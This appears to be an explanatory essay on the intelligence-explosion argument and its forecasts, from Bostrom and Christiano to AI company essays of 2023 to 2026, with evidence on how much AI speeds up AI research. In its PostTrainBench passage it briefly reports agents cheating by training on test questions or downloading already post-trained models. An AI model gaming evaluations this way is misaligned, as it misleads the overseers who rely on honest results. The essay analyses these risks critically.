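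The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Evolution favored larger brains because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, and nobody knows how to convert those benefits into skill at AI research. Human brains are also a single case, and evolution could improve them in ways, such as making them larger, that may have no equivalent in mature software. Yudkowsky himself presented the returns as an open problem and asked for formal models of them.

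Nick Bostrom, one of Vinge's critics in 1998, made the framework famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. This effort comes from the project's own staff, the outside world and, increasingly, the system itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence requires.

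The formula predicts nothing on its own because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by the improvement it produces. Suppose that after the crossover, optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence. How intelligence grows then depends on recalcitrance. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance is constant and linear if it rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth keeps slowing down. If it falls as intelligence rises, intelligence can reach infinity at a finite date.

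The forecast therefore depends on what Bostrom believed about recalcitrance. He thought it might be low around the human level, because a project could quickly buy more hardware and a system able to read could absorb the world's libraries. A weak system might also be a single insight away from becoming a strong one. He thought a slow takeoff, lasting decades or more, was possible but less likely than a faster one. His points about hardware and reading are weaker now, because developers already fill enormous data centres with chips and have trained models on much of the internet's text. But a system that learned far more from the same text could still make some of the quick gains he described.

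Bostrom's equation also treats intelligence as a quantity that can go on rising, an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers had examined in 2010.

### Christiano's continuous rise and Davidson's model

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would strengthen gradually. He reasoned that before anyone built an AI that was excellent at improving AI, someone would build one that was fairly good at it, and before that a mediocre one. Each would be worth a lot of money, so companies would build and use it. By the time the excellent system arrived, the weaker ones would already have sped up research and changed the economy, and the new system would be a modest improvement on them.

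Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be much faster than current growth, since the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. In his slow takeoff, AI transforms the world earlier than in a fast one, because large effects begin before the most powerful systems exist.

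The jump from chimpanzees to humans is an obvious counterexample, since a fairly small change in the brain led to spears, cities and spacecraft. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it left easy gains in that ability untouched until late. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and would take such gains as they appeared.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the first nuclear reactor is harder to dismiss. Physicists in Chicago built the reactor in 1942 by adding layers of uranium and graphite one at a time. Each layer made only a small difference until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other atom to split. After that, the reaction kept growing. Gradual progress in the parts can therefore produce a sudden change in the whole. The toy example has the same kind of threshold at g = 1, but just above it, growth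 is fast only if the rounds are short. The reactor's output doubled every two minutes, while a round of AI development takes months. As long as rounds remain that slow, Christiano's conclusion is more plausible.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned this gradual picture into a numerical model. His 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* replaced the scale of intelligence with the share of human cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, that AI can perform. The main input is "effective compute", the physical computing power in a training run multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The model runs in a circle:

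1. Companies spend more on training, and better chips and algorithms make each dollar go further.
2. The larger effective training run yields an AI that can do more tasks.
3. AI takes over those tasks, including some of the work of improving chips and algorithms.
4. Chips and algorithms then improve faster, and success attracts more spending.

Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could perform 20% of these tasks to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that the second system would need about ten thousand times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, that increase would take four years. In his model growth speeds up along the way, and his central estimate was about three years. The tasks that people still do slow the takeoff, because AI labour in the model can replace them only imperfectly.

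Davidson's answer depends heavily on the ten-thousandfold gap, for which he had little direct evidence. His model also assumes that enough effective compute will eventually produce every cognitive ability, but some may need ideas that larger training runs do not supply. The model improves on Bostrom's formula because spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency can all be measured, and critics can change one number and see how much the answer changes.

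### From a program to a company

Between 1985 and 2023, writers' descriptions of what would improve itself changed. In 2001, Yudkowsky described a single program rewriting its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave that idea its strictest form in the "Gödel machine", a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. In Davidson's model, an industry improves itself as AI gradually takes over the jobs of the people who make chips and train models.

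Researchers still build self-modifying programs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews recent ones. They mostly revise their own instructions, stored skills or surrounding code, and sometimes their weights. Their builders have given up on proof and test each change by experiment. The gains usually level off, and even the most sophisticated programs depend on external benchmarks and evaluation criteria.

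These results count against the 2001 picture more than against the newer one. An AI that does a researcher's job need not understand or edit its own weights. It can write code, run experiments on small models and help train a separate successor, using the same outside tests as human researchers. This wider loop is therefore easier to start, and it can start gradually. It is also slower, because it depends on data centres, experiments and training runs that take months, whereas a program editing its own code would be limited only by its own computation.

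## What AI company leaders have written since 2023

In 2023, AI company leaders began publishing their own versions of the intelligence-explosion argument. The earliest was OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman (2023) wrote in February. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He thought that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". Even if the transition started slowly, he expected its final stages to be fast.

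Altman presented the first premise, that AI can do AI research, only as a possibility. He gave no argument for the third, that the gains outrun the growing difficulty. He also wrote that progress could hit a wall, or could continue for a long time at the rate of the past decade. Both forecasts are hard to reconcile with fast final stages, and he didn't choose between them. He did conclude that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. He wanted developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, and he thought the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

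Altman's next essay on the subject, *The Intelligence Age*, appeared in September 2024. It is best known for his forecast that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Three thousand days from then is late 2032. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*, he based the forecast on the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which kept improving with scale. He mentioned the self-improvement loop only in passing, writing that AI systems will eventually be good enough to help make the next generation. He also named physical limits, writing that AI would need a great deal of energy and many chips, and that computing power had to become cheaper, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*.

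### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which discusses the limits on what AI could achieve more carefully than anything the other leaders have written. He described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

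He then asked how quickly such a country could change the world and rejected two extreme answers. One was that it would transform everything within seconds or days, which he called "the Singularity". The other was that extra intelligence would add very little, because real-world data or social habits already limit how fast the world changes.

To find an answer in between, he borrowed an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker, and it depends on what else is available. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He listed five things that could hold the returns down:

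- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ten days.
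- **Constraints from people.** Laws, clinical trials and habits are slow to change, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He expected intelligence to find ways around some of these limits in time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that make animal experiments unnecessary.

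Amodei's worked example is biology, where he thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress. He suggests that talent limits the number of such discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took about 25 more years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. He guesses that powerful AI would speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

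He also wrote that he was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average speed-up in the first case is at least as large. He held both views because he believed some delay was unavoidable. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes nine months. Ten thousand such projects running side by side would produce no finished treatments until the end of the third year, when thousands would be ready. More intelligence can increase the number of results without making the first ones arrive much sooner.

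Amodei discusses the intelligence explosion only in a footnote. He thought AI would probably be used to make more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine, because of diminishing returns to intelligence. He expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thought other factors would eventually limit what it could achieve. Of the five premises, he accepted the first two, barely discussed the third, and expressed doubts about the fourth and fifth.

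His limits apply much better to medicine than to AI research. An experiment on a small language model doesn't need cell cultures, volunteers or regulators, and researchers can make its data as good as they want. It does need chips and time, but his biological examples are little help in estimating how much of either a smarter researcher could save. The essay therefore gives a strong reason to expect cures to lag behind AI, but only a weak one to expect the feedback loop inside an AI company to be slow.

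### The 2025 essays

Altman (2025) published two further essays, in February and June. The February essay, *Three Observations*, does not mention AI improving AI, but in it Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each further step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last. Vinge had raised much the same relation in 1998 as a reason the Singularity might fail.

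Altman drew the opposite conclusion by adding two more observations. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If every step multiplied value by ten, value would only keep pace with spending. Altman claimed that later steps multiply it by more, so larger investments pay better. He saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

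He wrote that the price fell by a factor of about 150 between GPT-4 in early 2023 and a successor in mid-2024. He gave no figure for the rising value, though most of the argument depends on it. Even if he was right about value, that doesn't show that AI is getting easier to improve, because a company could earn growing profits from systems that were getting steadily harder to improve.

Altman made bolder claims in his June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He thought the most significant use of advanced AI might be to speed up AI research. He expected existing tools to help people build better AI systems and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that it differed from a system rewriting its own code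 without help.

He also described physical feedback loops. In one, the money AI earns pays for more data centres. In another, people build the first million humanoid robots by conventional methods. If those robots could then mine, drive trucks and run factories, they could build more robots, chip plants and data centres. The robots address the fourth premise because they would loosen the limits on energy and chips that he named in 2024, but building them would take far longer than changing a training program.

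In "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote that if AI allowed a decade of research in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. Those would be tenfold and 120-fold speed-ups, and he gave no reason to expect either. Towards the end of the essay, he described progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is true of any exponential at every point. A curve with a constant percentage growth rate contains no explosion, whereas even a tenfold speed-up would be a sharp break. The change would therefore be gentle if progress follows the smooth curve, but much less so if AI allows a decade of research in a month.

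"Singularity" in his title does not mean that something becomes infinite or that the future becomes impossible to foresee. He thought people could foresee a good deal, including that they would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. OpenAI's later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, similarly expected rapid gains in capability while daily life stayed "surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia. This expectation substantially qualifies the fifth premise.

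In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that his company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, but he gave no measurements. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that stay within limits and work on particular problems, such as medicine. He rejected the aim of building an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. His essay is mainly about which kind of AI to build, so it has little bearing on how fast an unrestricted self-improvement loop would run.

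### AI that builds its successor

Amodei had earlier discussed the loop in footnotes, but in January 2026 he put it in the opening pages of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up work on Anthropic's next generation of systems because it was writing much of the company's code. He thought the company might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next autonomously. He also thought powerful AI, as he had defined it in 2024, might be equally close but could take considerably longer.

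His view changed mostly in emphasis after 2024, since he had always expected AI to help make better AI. In 2024 he warned that the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine, but he later wrote that the ordinary trend probably underestimated the coming rate of progress. Over the same period, AI systems had gone from helping with code to writing much of it, which gave him a reason to change his mind.

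Amodei based the forecast on the scaling laws and the loop. The scaling laws are the finding that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He wrote that if this exponential trend continued, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. He also thought models were improving fairly evenly across abilities, which supports the fifth premise. In a note, he added that many effects on society might come a few years after the technology.

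Neither of these establishes the third premise. The trend in capabilities comes from a decade in which companies greatly increased their spending, chips and staff. Although it is good evidence of what happens when all those inputs grow, it is poor evidence of what would happen if AI researchers had to sustain progress without that growth. An AI could also build its successor even if the loop were weak, as in the toy example with g at 0.5. Even on the first premise, Amodei himself warns in a note that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job.

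To convey the stakes, Amodei imagined a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. That is two and a half times the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues estimated from computing capacity, but within the tenfold margin they allowed. Amodei asked readers to assess the country as a national security adviser would. He focused more on what it might already be able to do than on how quickly it would improve itself, and much of his essay would hold even if the self-improvement loop turned out to be weak.

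Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was almost as direct in May. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that people might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, setting off a process that would "utterly transform" the economy. The June essay he wrote with Marina Favaro, *When AI builds itself*, is more useful because it describes what might happen otherwise. Anthropic sets out three futures:

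1. Progress stalls, because returns diminish, research judgement proves impossible to train, or chips and energy run short.
2. AI does most of the development work, while people choose the research directions and judge the results.
3. AI systems build their successors, and the supply of computing power, or the rate at which they find ways to use it better, sets the pace.

Favaro and Clark consider the first scenario unlikely because none of the capabilities they can measure has stopped improving. They think the second is probably where things are heading, and they call the third plausible. Their essay is the only one here that describes what would happen if the third premise failed. Even then, they expect large changes as businesses catch up with what existing models can do.

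They also argue that if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, a conservative reading of their evidence still implies "compounding acceleration", because each researcher can steer far more work. That conclusion is too strong. By Amdahl's law, if people keep 5% of the work at their old pace, research can never go more than 20 times faster. Progress toward that limit would feel like acceleration, but the speedup would stop there unless the human share kept shrinking. The argument depends on their less conservative reading, that judgement is one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

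Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more doubtful about that last step. On a panel with Amodei at Davos in January 2026, he said it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a person in it. OpenAI's leaders have rejected the most extreme version as a goal. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from a plan by Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A company can hold that view and still automate its own research, so the view is little evidence of how fast the loop would run.

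### Pacing the frontier

In January Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Good and Vinge had reasoned in much the same way. Amodei thought development could be slowed slightly at most. Democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips and chip-making equipment, then use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully.

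Amodei asked for more later in the year. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a day to say hello. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a call for a slowdown in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it, and set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

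The speed limit would apply to the self-improvement loop itself, whereas earlier proposals, including Altman's in 2023, would have restricted the growth of computing power. Proposing such a limit makes sense only if its author thinks a runaway loop is a real possibility.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called this a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new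 frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

Only the 14-day wait acts directly on the loop. It lengthens each generation, the time from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. If a generation takes six months, two weeks adds about 8%. If AI shortened a generation to one month, the same two weeks would add nearly half. A fixed wait therefore has little effect now, but its effect would grow as the loop sped up, provided the company kept to it even when it delayed progress the most. The older models can keep working during the wait.

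Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, said the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is much less than six weeks, probably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay.

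The deeper disagreement is about what pacing has to achieve. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that safe AI is possible. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development to gain time and show that the United States is serious, followed by a hard effort to negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right about how many years are needed, slowing development only in the United States cannot be enough. Amodei's approach works better if companies can solve the safety problems during a delay of months, but nobody has shown that they can.

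Favaro and Clark had written in June that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that any developer that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. They thought a pause by one company alone would achieve much less, because it would mainly change who was ahead.

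### Compared with Good and Vinge

| Author and date | Claim about the loop | Expected speed | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2023 | AGI might accelerate its own progress | Fast in the final stages | Progress could hit a wall |
| Altman, September 2024 | AI will eventually help make better AI | Superintelligence perhaps in a few thousand days | Energy, chips, cost of computing |
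| Amodei, October 2024 | Probable, but with less effect than people might imagine | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Experiments, data, complexity, people, physics |
| Altman, February 2025 | None | Cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year | Intelligence rises only with the logarithm of resources |
| Altman, June 2025 | A "larval" form exists | Perhaps a decade of research in a year or a month | Unknown how far beyond human level AI can go |
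| Amodei, January 2026 | Already started | AI may build its successor in 1 to 2 years | Effects on society may lag by a few years |
| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | Under way, but people still set the direction | Full loop could come sooner than most institutions are ready for | Computing power, energy, human review, research judgement |

The company leaders are describing a research process they can watch, in which AI takes over one task after another from people who still work alongside it, whereas Good and Vinge reasoned about a machine that nobody had built. This makes the first premise much more concrete than it was in 1965 or 1993. It also removes the older argument's sharp starting point, because AI is already doing some of the research before any machine is ultraintelligent.

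Most of the leaders also predict slower change than Vinge did. Vinge thought the human era might last a month or two after the breakthrough, while most of them write of years. Altman does mention a "month", but as the time in which AI might do a decade of research. Several also name physical and social limits that Vinge hardly considered. Amodei's list of them is a fuller version of Max More's point, in his 1998 reply to Vinge, that even a very fast mind has to wait for experiments and for other people.

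Good and Vinge gave no argument for the third premise, and the leaders have added little. Amodei, Favaro and Clark point to trends that have not yet slowed. These are reasonable evidence for the next year or two, but they cannot show what happens once people and spending stop adding to the effort. Altman's logarithmic relationship between resources and intelligence is evidence against the premise, unless AI finds ways to get far more from the same resources.

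### The authors' interests

All of these writers lead or work for companies that need investors, customers and staff, and claiming that AI will soon transform everything helps attract all three. Amodei acknowledged this problem in 2024, when he explained that he had written little about AI's benefits partly to avoid looking like a propagandist. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for promoting what one already owns. Quartz observed that his January 2026 essay, which calls the trillions of dollars at stake a trap, "also reads as a positioning statement".

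In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the suspicion that Amodei is protecting his market position or stoking fear to slow his competitors. Ojha's reason is that Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and admits where he could be wrong. Amodei does both, but a good advocate would too, so this is weak evidence about his motives.

A better reply is that Good, Vinge and Solomonoff made the argument before these companies existed, when they had no language models to sell. Commercial interest can't explain why anyone believes in an intelligence explosion, though it could explain why company leaders are so confident about when it will come. The suspicion of commercial motive is strongest where a forecast is used to ask for money. *Three Observations* is the clearest case, because it gives its unsupported claim about rising value as the reason for investment to keep growing.

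The leaders see evidence that outsiders lack, including unreleased models and the daily work of their own researchers. Favaro and Clark published some of it, such as an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merges, which they say overstates the gain in productivity. Such admissions make the figures more credible, but a company still chooses which figures to publish, and nobody outside can tell what it left out. Past forecasts are easier to check. Altman predicted in June 2025 that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. He deserves some credit for that, but his forecast was about capability, and its success doesn't show how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

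A company's calls for restraint are more convincing when it gives something up. Export controls on chips hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so Anthropic sacrifices nothing by supporting them. A promise to pause if everyone else verifiably pauses requires nothing of the company until someone builds the means of verification. The six-week delay and the halt to general releases give competitors time and lose the company sales, so they are hard to explain as salesmanship alone, though a reputation for safety is also worth money to a company that sells to cautious businesses.

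On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay, which answers part of the accusation, but Anthropic still intends to train the model.

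The criticism that the leaders are racing recklessly does not fit easily with the suspicion that they are exaggerating to raise money, because if they are exaggerating, the loop is less dangerous than they claim and racing to build it is less reckless. If they are right about the loop, the charge of exaggeration fails and the complaint about racing becomes far more serious. Amodei's defence is that others would build it anyway and that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one. That may be true, but every company in the race, careless or not, can use the same defence.

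## Whether AI can do AI research

Good made the first premise, that AI systems can do AI research, true by definition. By late 2026 people can measure it, and the answer depends a great deal on what they measure. Company statements and news reports often mix up four quantities:

1. the share of code that AI writes
2. the share of research tasks that AI completes
3. researchers' productivity, or how much more they get done with AI than they would without it
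4. the speed of AI progress, or how quickly the models themselves improve

The first is the easiest to count and usually gives the most dramatic number. An intelligence explosion, however, is a change in the fourth.

### From lines of code to faster progress

An engineer might spend 40% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the same work would take 60% of the time, so the engineer would get about 1.7 times as much done. The real gain is smaller, because somebody has to check the code and because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. For the second reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

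The gain in research progress is smaller still than the gain in productivity, because research also needs chips. A team that prepares experiments four times as fast still has the same machines to run them on. Nobody knows how much a given productivity gain speeds up progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double in speed if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling it this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood interprets as researchers working about 40 times as fast.

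The table shows what the two estimates imply, assuming that every doubling of researchers' speed raises the speed of progress by the same percentage.

| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Progress speeds up by (Redwood's guess) | Progress speeds up by (Anthropic's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 2 |

So a company whose AI writes every line of code might improve its models only 10% to 25% faster than before.

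### What the companies report

By Anthropic's count, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code that the company's engineers merged into its main codebase by May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is, if anything, an undercount, since other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

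Merged code per engineer rose eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's evidence on productivity itself is mainly its employees' opinions. In March it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

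METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, was more critical of an earlier survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates the company's research and development work on an automation scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At the level called "AI leads", a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. About 26% of the work had reached that level by August. Chan and colleagues give the March figure as 1%. Yang reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26%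 AI研发工作*, a Chinese news report, that more than 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, "AI collaborates". Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

This is a better measure than lines of code because it covers the whole research process. But a jump from 1% to 26% in five months can exaggerate the change. If AI's share of the work rises from just under half to just over half in many kinds of work, they may all cross into "AI leads" at about the same time, even though the people doing the work notice only a modest difference. Anthropic also did the rating itself.

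OpenAI looks at the tasks its researchers give to AI agents, systems that work through a job by themselves, running code and using other tools. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

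OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel published in November, estimated that in October agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

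These percentages describe only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The success rate understates the agents' improvement if researchers delegate more ambitious tasks as the agents get better, and overstates it if researchers learn which tasks to keep for themselves. The word "unaided" in the November figure also matters, because in OpenAI's September data people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

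Spending gives a rough indication of how useful AI agents are to researchers. At the prices customers pay, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report. Researchers presumably run so many agents because they find them useful, but they don't pay the bill, and results may not have risen fourfold along with use. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since it began counting in January 2025, but its supply of chips had grown a lot over the same period.

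### Tests from outside

The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The last increase is three doublings in 12 months, which matches Anthropic's figure of roughly four months per doubling for recent progress. Earlier, the time horizon doubled every seven months.

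A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much research lacks. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can replace an employee for 12 hours. The trend in horizons is more informative than the level, and it looks the same when the required success rate is 80%.

The measure is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. METR found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks could measure. By November METR had published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

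Other tests use AI research itself. RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a chip. METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts. With two hours to work, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The agents tried many quick ideas but gained less from extra time than the people did.

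Such results go out of date quickly. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Real training runs won't become 52 times as fast, because a company's own code leaves far less room for improvement than the starting code in the test. The comparison with a skilled person is still fair, and the model is far ahead on this kind of well-defined problem.

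PostTrainBench tests a larger part of AI research. It gives an agent a small pretrained model, one chip and ten hours to post-train it. In results from early 2026, the best agent's models scored about 23% on average, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged about 51%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. The comparison favors the developers, who had far more than ten hours and one chip, and newer agents would probably do better.

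The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is one of two projects that have automated most of the research process. The system, which *Nature* described in March 2026, generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Its makers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored well enough for acceptance. That is a real achievement, but workshops accept much weaker papers than the conferences that host them.

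The other project, at Anthropic, studied a measurable problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the 97% result overstates how well the agents solved the general problem.

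Software has the same difficulty. SWE-bench, a widely used test, gives a model a real bug report and counts the repair as a success if it passes the project's automated checks. METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review repairs that had passed, and they would have rejected about half. Automated checks cover only the cases someone thought to test, while maintainers also care whether the code fits the rest of the program and whether the next person can understand it. The repairs came from models of 2024 and 2025. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

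A more recent test suggests that there is still a gap between how well models do on benchmarks and how well they do jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. It reports in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

### Trials with software developers

Only an experiment can show what people would have done without AI. In METR's first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

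The slowdown is out of date, since the programmers were using tools from early 2025, but their mistake about their own speed is still relevant. If programmers can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on tasks they finished days earlier, then a survey in which researchers say they produce four times as much should be heavily discounted.

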